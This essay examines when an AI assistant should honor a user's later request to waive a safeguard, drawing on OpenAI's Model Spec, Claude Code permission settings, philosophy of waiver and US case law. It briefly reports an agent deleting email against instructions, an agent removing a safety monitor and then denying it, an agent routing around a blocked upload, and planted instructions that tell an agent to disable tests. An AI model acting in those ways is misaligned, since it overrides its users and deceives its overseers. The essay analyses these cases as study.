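# When an AI Assistant Should Honor a User's Request to Waive a Safeguard

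## Safeguards a user sets and requests to lift them

People who let an AI assistant handle their email, files or money often give it protective instructions in advance, such as never to delete anything without asking or never to spend above a certain sum. Some of them later tell the assistant to drop the instruction. Usually they have just changed their plans, and arguing would annoy them. But sometimes the later request is what the user wanted protection from, and sometimes it didn't come from the user. The assistant therefore has to work out when to honor the later request.

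An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) to respond to requests in ordinary words. It becomes an agent when it can also operate other software and carry out several steps without the user approving each one. Agents now handle email and calendars, reorganize files, order goods and alter code, according to *DelegationBench* (2026), a study of when agents should ask before acting. More recently, they have begun to handle money. ChatGPT's Wallet feature lets its agents make purchases for the user, as Bonk (2026) reported in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*. Users can also connect Google's Gemini assistant to their bank accounts for spending analysis but not for purchases, Bonk wrote in *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts*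 (2026). The Canadian financial company Wealthsimple has launched an assistant that can help users move money and place trades, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wealthsimple launches AI banking assistant that can help move money, place trades* (2026).

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the American Law Institute's legal definition of an agent as one who acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". The paper distinguishes ability from permission, so being able to delete a file does not give an agent permission to delete it. The definition does not settle what control means when the same principal has given conflicting instructions at two different times.

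A standing safeguard is a protective instruction or setting that a user gave earlier and meant to apply to later actions. It can be a sentence in a chat or a rule in a menu. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the menu version with 35 people from outside the software industry. Each set four rules for a simulated assistant, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Yan sees a gap between preference and commitment in these choices, because "ask" postpones the decision until the action comes up, while "never" settles it beforehand. This matters for waivers because someone who chose "ask" expects to say yes now and then, while someone who chose "never" presumably does not.

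The form of a safeguard also affects how long it lasts. In the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a second model reviews actions before they run. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that if the user has written "don't push" (do not upload the code), this reviewer blocks matching actions until the user lifts the boundary in a later message. But the reviewer re-reads the boundary from the conversation each time, so the boundary can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space (compaction). For a firmer safeguard, the user can add a "deny" rule to the settings. Anthropic notes that user intent cannot override this rule, so the user has to change the setting to lift it.

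Users have good reason to set safeguards. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) wanted a general-purpose agent to confirm irreversible and externally visible actions, and they regretted unauthorized action rather than incorrect output. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts users' own reports of failed delegation, counts 276 reports of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking and 81 of agents asking when they should have proceeded. People are probably quicker to report a lost file than a needless question, so these counts may overstate the need for caution. An assistant that treated every waiver with suspicion would ask more needless questions.

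### Three cases

In the first case, INBOX, a user asks an assistant to go through a mailbox and tells it, "suggest deletions, delete nothing until I say so". The assistant produces a list, and the user answers, "fine, delete them all".

INBOX resembles a real incident. In February 2026, the safety researcher Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The routine had worked for weeks in a test inbox (Fortune, 2026). But Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails. Yue typed "Stop don't do anything" on a phone, to no effect, and had to run to the computer. Unlike the user in INBOX, Yue never gave the go-ahead.

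In TRANSFER, the assistant can make payments from the user's account. The user has told it, "never send more than $500 without a day's wait, even if I insist". At 11 p.m. the user writes, "forget the wait, send $4,000 now".

In REPOSITORY, the assistant works on a code repository, which stores a program's files and their history. The user has said "never turn off the test checks", meaning the automatic tests that each change must pass. The assistant then downloads a file containing a statement that the user has approved turning the checks off.

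In all three cases, a protective instruction is followed by words that would undo it, but the cases differ in kind. The INBOX instruction ends when the user says so (its release condition), so a user who says so is not overriding it. The TRANSFER instruction is self-binding, meaning that the user foresaw the later request and told the assistant not to comply. In REPOSITORY, the user may have said nothing since giving the original instruction. Someone may have planted the later words for an assistant to find and obey (an injected instruction), or a colleague may have written them in good faith about some other job.

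The safeguards also protect against different risks. INBOX guards against the assistant misjudging which mail matters, a risk that is smaller once the user has looked through the list. TRANSFER guards against the user's own haste, so a hasty message asking to lift it doesn't reduce the risk. The REPOSITORY rule exists mostly because disabling a failing test is the easy way for a person or an agent to make a problem go away.

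Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, some of which involve similar situations. From these cases they drew up a list of 14 pressures, including an expired instruction that still seems to apply, a standing setting that conflicts with a current instruction, and a forged approval. They then built 286 tasks around these pressures and ran them with four models. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and setting the models to reason harder made almost no difference. This is indirect evidence about waivers, because the simulated user has a fixed intent, refuses any unauthorized action the agent proposes, and never changes their mind. The tests measure whether agents stay within a boundary, so they don't show how well agents handle a user who moves it.

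### Who set the safeguard, and whom it protects

Whether a user can lift a safeguard depends first on who set it. It may come from the user, from the developer that trains the model, or from the platform, meaning the product, employer or service through which the user reaches the assistant. Anthropic counts all three among Claude's "principals," which are Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its technology, and end users. Third parties, such as a bank or a colleague, are not principals, but they can have safeguards of their own and a lot to lose.

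| Who set it | Example | Whom it protects | Could the user waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The day's wait in TRANSFER | The user | Yes, in principle |
| User | "Never forward my sister's medical letters" | The sister | The instruction, yes; the sister's claim to privacy, no |
| Developer (hard rule) | No help with making a bomb | The public | No |
| Developer (default) | No abusive language toward the user | The user | Yes, where the developer allows it |
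| Platform | An employer's ban on releasing software unreviewed | The employer and its customers | Only as far as the platform allows |
| Third party | A bank's daily transfer limit | The bank and its customers | No; the user has to ask the bank |

Developers' rules distinguish hard rules from defaults. OpenAI gives each instruction an authority level based on its source, and keeps a small set of rules that neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override. One of these rules prohibits helping a user build a bomb, but a user who asks for a roast will generally get one, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse.

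Platform rules also vary in strictness. Anthropic's settings for Claude Code separate hard blocks, which apply whatever the user wants, from soft blocks, which give way if the user's message "directly and specifically describes the exact action". Employees can add entries to their organization's rules but cannot remove any. However, an exception that an employee adds can override one of the organization's soft blocks, and Anthropic warns that the arrangement is not a hard boundary. Whoever sets a safeguard can therefore let users lift it. Users can likewise give someone else a say in lifting their own safeguards, for instance by telling the assistant that a spouse must agree to any large payment.

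A safeguard that a user sets may also protect other people. In REPOSITORY, a programmer who works alone could switch off the checks without answering to anyone. If colleagues build on the same code, the checks protect them as well. If the employer requires the checks, the user is only repeating a rule they have no power to waive. The most difficult cases involve safeguards that people set purely for their own protection, because the assistant cannot point to anyone else's rights as a reason to refuse.

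### Requests that resemble a waiver

A waiver request is a present instruction to set aside a standing safeguard, either once or for good. A user can make one with a single keystroke. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, for example, one of the possible answers approves the command and also switches the session to automatic mode, where routine prompts stop. Anthropic explains that prompts from the user's own "ask" rules lack this option because those prompts continue in automatic mode anyway.

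Some messages that sound like waivers only clarify what the safeguard already covered. *DelegationBench* gives the example of the instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder". Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to carry that out, but permanently deleting it may not be. Likewise, a user who said "delete nothing" and now adds "the Trash is fine, I meant permanent deletion" gives up no protection they intended to have. But people can also present a change of mind as a clarification ("I never meant the newsletters"), and the assistant can judge only from the words and the circumstances. Models also judge such borderline cases inconsistently. In *DelegationBench*, presenting the same decision in equivalent ways changed how often a single model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points.

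Other requests fall within what the rule already permits. In TRANSFER, the user can have $400 sent at 11 p.m., or $4,000 sent tomorrow night after the day's wait, without breaking the rule. Strictly speaking, INBOX belongs here too, since the user is doing what the instruction provided for. It becomes a waiver request only if it goes beyond the release condition, for example if "them all" means every message in the mailbox rather than just the ones on the list, or if the user adds "and don't ask next time". It also matters who decides that a condition has been met. If a user has written "wait until I review before deploying", Anthropic does not let Claude lift the boundary on its own judgment that the review has happened.

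Following the letter of a rule is not always enough, however. Suppose the TRANSFER user asks for eight back-to-back payments of $500. Each payment complies with the rule's wording, but together they defeat the safeguard. It is hard to see this as anything but an implicit request to waive it.

A request to stop or to be more careful adds protection, so most of the doubts about a waiver matter less. An impostor who tells the assistant to pause usually wastes a little of the user's time, which is much less harmful than getting it to send $4,000. Yue's messages were requests of this kind, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which users tried and failed to redirect an agent, and only action from outside the interaction ended the behavior. But a request that contains the word "stop" can also loosen a safeguard, as "stop asking me" and "stop the tests" do. Stopping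 can also do damage when the assistant has deleted the old copy of a file but not yet written the new one.

### What the cases leave open

Even INBOX, which looks the simplest, requires the assistant to decide what "them all" refers to and whether a quick "fine" from someone who may not have read the list is enough to justify deleting mail that nobody can restore.

In TRANSFER, one person gives two conflicting instructions. Usually the later one takes precedence. The case raises the question of whether "even if I insist" changes that and, if it does, why the earlier instruction should bind the same person at 11 p.m. The assistant would receive the same message whether the user had an emergency bill to pay that night, had been drinking, or was typing what a stranger dictated over the phone.

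In REPOSITORY, how could the assistant find out whether the user approved anything? The user may have done so last week in a conversation with a colleague, who then wrote the line in the file. Would that count as telling the assistant? If the approval appeared in the chat, typed from the user's own account, would there be anything left to check?

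## The default that the later instruction wins

When two instructions from the same user conflict, OpenAI wants its models to follow the later one. This rule, called supersession, is part of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. It covers instructions from sources of equal authority, so it applies to a user who sets a safeguard on Monday and asks to drop it on Thursday.

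The newest version of the Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. The October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) sets out the selection procedure in detail, and its central hierarchy of instructions has hardly changed since. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an older one and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The document describes an aim that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

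### How a model selects the instructions that apply

The model first collects candidate instructions. These include every instruction in the Model Spec and any instruction in the plain text of a message from OpenAI, a developer (a business or person building a product on the model) or the user. Instructions in quoted passages, files and tool results don't count unless someone with authority has told the model to follow them.

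Each candidate then takes the authority level of the place it came from.

| Authority level | Where the instruction comes from | Can a user's message lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec's fixed rules | No |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a message to the model | No |
| Developer | Mainly whoever built the application | No |
| User | The user's messages, and some defaults in the Model Spec | Yes, by an explicit instruction |
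| Guideline | Weaker defaults in the Model Spec | Yes, explicitly or through context |
| None | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | There is nothing to lift |

Until September 2025, OpenAI gave its fixed rules the same rank as system messages, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The fixed rules now have a separate root level, which makes it clear which rules no conversation can override.

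Finally, the model discards any candidate instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranking one, that looks like a mistake, or that a later message at the same level has superseded.

A later message can supersede an earlier one by contradicting it, overriding it, or changing the context so that the earlier one no longer matters. Changes of context are the risky kind for safeguards. For example, a user might say "delete nothing until I say so" while working on a mailbox, then move on to planning a holiday. The user has not contradicted the instruction, but a model might treat it as part of a finished job. When it is unclear whether the context has changed, OpenAI advises the model to lean toward assuming that the earlier context still applies, if that is plausible, and to use common-sense cues such as how much time has passed between messages.

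This presumption helps preserve a standing safeguard, since a user doesn't lift it just by changing the subject. The cue about time is less helpful. A long gap is a fair sign that someone who asked about train times has moved on, but people who say "never" presumably mean it to outlast a gap. The model can also lose the safeguard in a long conversation, as happened to Yue. ChatGPT shortens overlong conversations too, and the user may not know which parts are still available to the model. If the safeguard is gone, the model follows the later instruction without comparing the two.

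OpenAI's defaults differ in what it takes to override them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the 2026 version of the Model Spec lets only an explicit instruction override objectivity. A user can ask the model to argue one side, but the model should not do so just because it thinks the user wants to hear it. Context can also override guidelines, so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

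A similar distinction protects users' own instructions from vague later remarks. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarized the order within a level as "Explicit > Implicit, then Later > Earlier". On that reading, timing decides only between equally explicit instructions. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, explains that under the 2026 version, likewise, preferences a model has inferred from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. So a user who grumbles "this is taking forever" has not lifted a rule about asking before deleting. Cornelißen adds that the model should not turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user says so, so someone who skips the wait for one payment would still have the safeguard for the next.

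### INBOX and TRANSFER under the rule

In INBOX, both messages come from the user in plain text, and no higher-ranking instruction forbids deleting mail. "Fine, delete them all" applies because it is later and explicit. The model hardly has to rely on the rule that later instructions replace earlier ones, because the earlier instruction already included a way to end it.

The assistant still has to decide how to delete the mail. The 2025 version has a similar case in which a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional email. OpenAI's recommended reply offers to show the user a list before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional mail instead of deleting it. The INBOX user has already had a list, so offering another would only be annoying. Moving the mail to the trash would still be a sensible precaution if the mailbox allows it.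 If "them all" refers to today's list, "delete nothing until I say so" still applies to tomorrow's mail.

In TRANSFER, the rule produces the result the user had tried to prevent. Both instructions are explicit and come from the user, and "forget the wait, send $4,000 now" contradicts the earlier one. The later instruction also overrides the words "even if I insist," because they are part of the earlier message. Whether one instruction overrides another depends on who sent each and when, so an instruction about how to treat later instructions gets no special status.

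Other parts of the Model Spec can delay the payment, but they don't stop it. A model should disregard an instruction that it suspects is a mistake, such as one with a missing "not", but a user who writes "forget the wait" clearly remembers the wait. OpenAI also wants agents to keep strictly to an agreed scope of autonomy, which can include a spending limit, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. But the user can explicitly change that scope. OpenAI recommends checking with the user before a costly action if an instruction seems to conflict with what the user otherwise wants. Cornelißen describes an example from the 2026 version in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. Someone who is set on sending the money will answer "yes" within seconds instead of waiting a day.

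Most people who use an assistant never write its developer instructions, but those who build their own on OpenAI's models can get around this default, because a developer can also be the end user. If they put the day's wait in the developer instructions, it outranks a message they type into the chat at 11 p.m. The earlier instruction then wins because of where they put it, even though the same person wrote both.

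OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the 2026 version, calls for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address. That is of limited use in TRANSFER, where the user has given two conflicting instructions about the situation. But the new version does discuss regret. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's later view as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz summarizes this as warning people about foolish choices and then letting them make those choices.

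This works well enough for the angry email. It fits TRANSFER less well, because the user there has already written down a decision about late-night insistence, so the assistant doesn't have to predict anything.

Mowshowitz views the new Model Spec favorably overall, calling the old one "a solid document" and the new one similar in philosophy and practice. But two complaints bear on TRANSFER. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI moved the principle of controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it, but also relays an AI model's opinion that the move makes no functional difference. The main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The bill-paying example seems to have this problem, since almost anyone would want an agent to ask about changed bank details. An example in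 which the user had told the model in advance to refuse would be more instructive.

### The case for deferring to the present user

There are still good reasons for the default. The user who is present now will bear the consequences, knows the current facts and can correct earlier mistakes, and software should not overrule people about their own affairs. All four premises are plausible, but they don't all favor the present user over the earlier one.

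If the $4,000 goes to the wrong person, the user loses it and the assistant loses nothing. That is a strong reason to let the user decide rather than the assistant. It is a much weaker reason to follow what the user says at 11 p.m. over what they said a week earlier, because the user will feel most of the loss the next morning, and the earlier instruction was an attempt to protect them from it. The argument also assumes that the whole loss falls on the user, which is false when part of it falls on someone else, as it could on colleagues in REPOSITORY.

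The claim about current facts is strongest in INBOX, where the user gave the original instruction before the list existed. The TRANSFER user, too, may know about a bill that nobody could have foreseen. But users don't always pay attention to the facts in front of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to care because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts. Still, most testers approved the command even though the prompt showed it to them.

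The testers only had to agree to something the software proposed, whereas the TRANSFER user had to think of the safeguard and name it to waive it. The form of a decision seems to affect how closely people look at it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though plans may also give users more to object to. Someone who writes "forget the wait" has probably given the wait more thought than someone clicking "yes" for the fiftieth time, but may still have given very little thought to the payment.

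The best reason for the default is probably that it lets users correct mistakes. If earlier instructions prevailed, a user who typed $50 instead of $500 would be stuck with the error, and rules that people set months ago and forgot would pile up. In TRANSFER, however, the same reason favors the earlier instruction, because the user can still send the money tomorrow if the assistant waits, but may be unable to get it back if the assistant sends it tonight. The reasoning favors the later instruction if the payment cannot wait, for example because a bill is due at midnight and the penalty is heavy.

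The premise about software is close to OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI wants its models to follow the chain of command (its ranking of instructions) and not to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. In the 2026 version of its Model Spec, it warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism or worse. There are also practical reasons why few people would want current models to decide when a user is fit to spend their own money. The models in *DelegationBench* often judged the same decision differently when only its presentation changed. Constantin also reports that, a week before the new Model Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

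But an assistant that enforces the wait in TRANSFER isn't obviously overruling the user, who wrote the rule, chose the sum and foresaw that they would insist on skipping the wait. Refusing because of the assistant's own views about prudent spending would be paternalistic, but it is less clear whether refusing because of the user's earlier instruction is. The premise doesn't settle which of the user's two decisions should count.

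Another argument for the default is that it keeps users in control. If an instruction to ignore all later messages were always binding, careless users could lock themselves out of their own assistant, and attackers could try to plant such an instruction. OpenAI requires that when an agent delegates work to other agents, those agents also respect later changes to the scope, including requests to stop. Any exception for TRANSFER would still have to let users stop the agent. This seems feasible, because a request to stop is usually easy to tell from a request to pay sooner.

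### Settings outside the conversation

A safeguard can be a setting, which a message in the chat cannot override, instead of an instruction that may conflict with other instructions.

Claude Code has such rules, which Anthropic calls hard denies. They apply to the classifier, the second model that reviews actions in automatic mode. One category covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve such an action, so telling Claude "I really do want this uploaded" should have no effect. A user who wants it done has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. Customers can add their own hard-deny rules.

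The user can still waive the safeguard, but has to do so through a different act. This is morally quite different from a refusal that the user cannot get past. A hard-deny rule that users set for themselves is like a friend who won't go to the shop to buy them cigarettes but leaves them free to go, whereas a friend who locks their cigarettes away takes an option from them. Users can still upload the code themselves, so the objection that software has overruled a person is much weaker.

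Requiring users to switch off a rule in the settings also means the assistant doesn't have to guess their condition from a late-night message. Everyone who wants the action takes the same step, drunk or sober, and nobody has to prove to the assistant that they are competent. Taking that step also shows that the user knows about the rule and wants it gone, which a reply of "sure, whatever" does not show.

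How much a waiver shows about what the user has considered depends on the effort it takes. In the command-line version of Claude Code, users switch modes with a keyboard shortcut. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Many people evidently get used to switching protections off, and once they do it out of habit, it is weak evidence of what they have considered. OpenAI similarly warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything.

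Automatic mode partly counteracts this habit. While it is on, the software suspends any user-written permission broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes, so commands still reach the classifier. The settings file does not change, and the permission applies again when the user changes mode.

A later setting still overrides an earlier one. If a user adds a hard-deny rule on Monday and deletes it on Thursday, the deletion stands, but a remark in the chat no longer counts as a decision to lift the rule. This might not be enough for TRANSFER. If the day's wait were an ordinary setting, the user could open the menu at 11:01, remove the wait and have the money sent at 11:02. That minute may be enough for second thoughts, but the user asked for a day, and only a setting that itself took time to loosen would provide that. Meanwhile, a user who had a real emergency and didn't know where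 to find the menu might miss the payment altogether.

A setting also works only if the assistant accepts the block. When the classifier stops an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. Looking for another route is useful unless that route defeats the purpose of the rule. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site before the classifier blocked it. The equivalent in TRANSFER would be splitting the $4,000 into eight payments of $500. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 Model Spec adds a note against circumventing restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

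Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026, as Constantin noted. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model that cannot complete a task within the rules must fail the task rather than work around them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The requirement to fail covers what the assistant should do while a rule is in force, but it cannot settle whether the user has lifted the rule. If the day's wait in TRANSFER were a setting, the assistant would tell the user that it had not sent the $4,000, and could explain where to change the setting.

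## What makes a waiver valid

A user can delete a rule from the settings or type "forget the wait" without really giving up the protection. Similarly, a patient who signs a consent form for an operation that nobody has explained has not really consented. OpenAI's rule that the later instruction wins depends mostly on the words and their order. Philosophers and courts have asked what else must be true before such words count.

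A waiver is the use of a normative power, a person's ability to change what others owe them just by communicating the intention to do so. According to Essert (2016) in *Legal Powers in Private Law*, legal powers are special because using one does not require changing anything else in the world. A landlord who tells a tenant "forget this month's rent" moves no money, but the tenant no longer owes the rent. A waiver removes someone else's obligation, whereas a person who makes a promise communicates the intention to take one on, as Owens (2016) explains in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*.

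Whether software can owe anyone anything is doubtful, but little here depends on it. "The assistant must not delete the mail" can mean that deleting it would wrong the user, and that the people who built or ran the assistant would be accountable for it. If the user validly waives the safeguard, deleting the mail no longer wrongs anyone.

A waiver doesn't have to be wise to be valid, because the power to waive works through a person's will. Kanygina (2021), in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence*, points out that people can release others from a promise even when doing so brings them no benefit. So the TRANSFER user does not have to show that the money is well spent. But a waiver has little force when the person's will is badly impaired. Kanygina writes that if a drunk or confused person releases someone from an obligation, the obligation remains.

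### The conditions, tested on the cases

A waiver is valid only if the person giving it has authority over the protection and the capacity to decide about it. They must know what they are giving up, give it up voluntarily and communicate the decision. The waiver must also cover the act in question.

An explanation or a night to reconsider can fix most problems with a waiver, but neither can give the user authority they lack. A programmer cannot waive test checks that their employer requires, however well informed and sincere they are. Similarly, a user who has given their spouse a say over large payments also needs the spouse's agreement to waive that safeguard.

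In INBOX, the user can give a valid waiver without having read every message on the list, since people can knowingly leave details to someone else, as when a diner asks the waiter to choose. But a user who thinks deleted mail goes to the trash, when the assistant is about to erase it permanently, doesn't know what they are giving up by saying "delete them all". Neither does a user who thinks the list has 40 messages when it has 4,000.

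The user also has to remember the safeguard. Suppose someone sets a safeguard in March, has forgotten it by June, and types "clear out my inbox". The June message may well override the safeguard under OpenAI's rule for conflicting instructions, but it isn't a valid waiver, because nobody can knowingly give up a protection they have forgotten. The assistant could fix this with a one-line reminder.

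A waiver can be voluntary even when the user is under a good deal of pressure. If the TRANSFER user has a bill due at midnight, they have few options, but paying is still their own decision. It is not their own decision in the same way if someone is threatening them, or if a caller who claims to work for their bank is dictating the message. The caller's manipulation can undermine the user's choice even if the user feels perfectly free.

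Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time. After several drinks, the TRANSFER user may still be able to decide about old newsletters but not about $4,000. A person can also lack capacity without being pressured, or have full capacity while frightened and under heavy pressure. Doctors have to judge capacity when a patient with dementia cancels an earlier directive about treatment, but they can talk to the patient in person, while an assistant usually has only a line of text and the time of day to go on.

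Philosophers disagree about whether every normative power requires communication. Koch, in *Normative powers without conventions* (2024), defends the view that a person must communicate a suitable intention, even if no social practice gives the words their force. Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers* (2020), imagines someone alone on their deathbed who might exercise such a power privately. Waiving a safeguard seems to require communication, though, because the user gave the safeguard to the assistant to act on. A user who privately decides to drop the test checks has not waived them until they tell the assistant.

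An assistant also can't treat a safeguard as waived because it predicts the user would agree to waive it. The philosopher Paul Schofield gives the example of a person who knows that a homeowner would let them in if they asked. That knowledge doesn't entitle them to walk in without asking. An agent that turns off the checks in REPOSITORY because the user "would surely approve" makes the same mistake, even if its prediction is correct.

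Finally, a waiver applies only within its scope. "Delete them all" covers the messages listed in INBOX, but probably not one that arrived while the user was typing. Scope is difficult to judge in practice, as Anthropic found when it built a program to do so.

### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

Voluntariness comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) faced this problem in *Harm to Self* in deciding when the criminal law may stop adults from harming themselves. As Arneson (2005) explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, which allows interference with a fully voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. He accepted soft paternalism, which allows interference only when the choice is not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is.

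The standard illustration comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, perhaps without knowing the danger, and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may pull him back, because the man presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man is an adult in his right mind, knows about the danger and still wants to cross, the passer-by has to let him.

Feinberg described a perfectly voluntary choice as one that a competent person makes without coercion, manipulation, mistaken beliefs, or temporary distortions such as exhaustion, strong emotion, alcohol or severe time pressure. Few choices meet this description, so Feinberg asked only that a choice be voluntary enough for the purpose. He set a higher standard for choices with graver risks or harms that are harder to reverse.

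A variable standard fits the cases quite well. A sleepy "fine" is enough for moving promotional mail to the trash, because the user can get it back, but not for erasing ten years of correspondence. In TRANSFER, the sum is large, the bank may not be able to recover it, and Feinberg lists both the hour and the hurry as distortions. Under a fixed standard, an assistant would have to either question users about newsletters or send $4,000 on a mumbled approval.

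But the sliding standard may reintroduce hard paternalism. Imagine two users who are equally tired, well informed and sure of what they want. One asks the assistant to skip the wait for a payment of $600 and the other for a payment of $4,000. If the assistant sends only the smaller payment, it treats the users differently solely because of the size of the possible loss. Yet harm to the person choosing was supposed to be no reason for interfering with a voluntary choice. For a grave enough harm, the standard could rise so high that no one would meet it, which would amount to a prohibition. Shafer-Landau, in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005), calls Feinberg's case against paternalism the most thorough critique yet by a liberal philosopher, but says he once accepted it and is now less sure.

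Higher stakes make it more important to know whether a choice is really the person's own. A bank clerk checks identification more carefully for a $40,000 withdrawal than for a $40 one, without having any view on how customers should spend their money. If the assistant mistakes a confused request for a real choice, the user may lose $4,000, whereas wrongly doubting a real choice takes only a minute of the user's time. So it makes sense to require better evidence for the larger payment, out of respect for what the user wants.

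This reply addresses only part of Feinberg's proposal, which raises the required degree of voluntariness as well as the required evidence of it. Even if the assistant knew exactly how tired and hasty the two users were, and so needed no more evidence, it would still treat them differently. Feinberg could answer that a larger decision gives a person more to understand, so the same tiredness impairs the decision more. That is plausible for a complicated investment, but less so for payments that differ only in amount.

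In practice, the standard avoids hard paternalism because a person can meet it without changing their choice. The assistant in TRANSFER can ask whether the user knows that the bank may be unable to reverse the payment. A user who answers yes has met the standard. If the assistant also asks whether the purchase is sensible, or keeps asking questions until the user gives up, it is judging the choice itself. The TRANSFER user has also set their own standard, that the wish to pay must last a day. An assistant that applies the user's standard doesn't need to judge how dangerous it is to send $4,000.

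### Who raised the idea

American courts have long had to decide whether people who gave up a protection meant to. In *Johnson v. Zerbst* (1938), a case about the right to a lawyer in federal criminal trials, the U.S. Supreme Court described a waiver as ordinarily "an intentional relinquishment or abandonment of a known right or privilege". Under that ruling, judges should presume that defendants have not waived a fundamental right. If a defendant has no lawyer, the trial court must decide whether that person waived the right intelligently, which depends on their background, experience and conduct.

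This high standard does not apply to every protection. In 1973, the Court declined to extend it to people who let the police search their property, and required only that they consent voluntarily. For the assistant, the difference matters most for protections the user never chose, because someone who turns off a default setting may never have known what it did, while a person who wrote "never send more than $500 without a day's wait" knew about the rule when they wrote it.

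The U.S. Supreme Court's *Edwards v. Arizona* (1981) added a requirement. In January 1976, police arrested Edwards on charges of robbery, burglary and murder. He agreed to answer questions but then said he wanted a lawyer before making a deal, so the questioning stopped. When two detectives came to the jail the next morning, Edwards told a guard that he did not want to talk to anyone, and the guard replied that he had to. The detectives read him his rights again and played him a recording of an alleged accomplice implicating him, and he confessed.

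The Arizona courts admitted Edwards's confession because they found it voluntary. The Supreme Court reversed, partly because those courts had not separately asked whether Edwards understood his right to a lawyer and knowingly gave it up. It also set a new rule that once a suspect in custody asks for a lawyer, the police may not question them again until a lawyer is available, unless the suspect reopens the conversation. If the police reopen it, the suspect's willingness to answer does not establish a waiver, even after a new warning about their rights.

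The Court added that Edwards was not "powerless to countermand his election". If he had asked for the meeting himself, the police could have listened to whatever he volunteered. But a suspect who reopens the conversation does not automatically waive his right. If the police then begin to question him, a court must still decide whether he knowingly gave it up.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Maryland v. Shatzer* (2010) limited how long this protection lasts. Shatzer, who was in prison for another crime, refused in 2003 to talk to a detective without a lawyer. In 2006 a different detective visited, and Shatzer signed a waiver and incriminated himself. The Court allowed the statements to be used. It reasoned that the *Edwards* rule is meant to stop the police from badgering suspects into giving up a right they have already claimed, and that this pressure fades once a suspect returns to normal life.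 The Court set the limit at 14 days out of investigative custody, which it considered enough time to readjust, talk to friends or a lawyer, and recover from the effects of being held. It counted Shatzer's return to the ordinary prison population as a return to normal life.

Time in an interrogation cell does not count toward the 14 days, which start only after the suspect leaves that kind of custody. The Court also considered that the rule excludes some voluntary confessions. When the danger of badgering is low, that drawback outweighs the rule's benefits.

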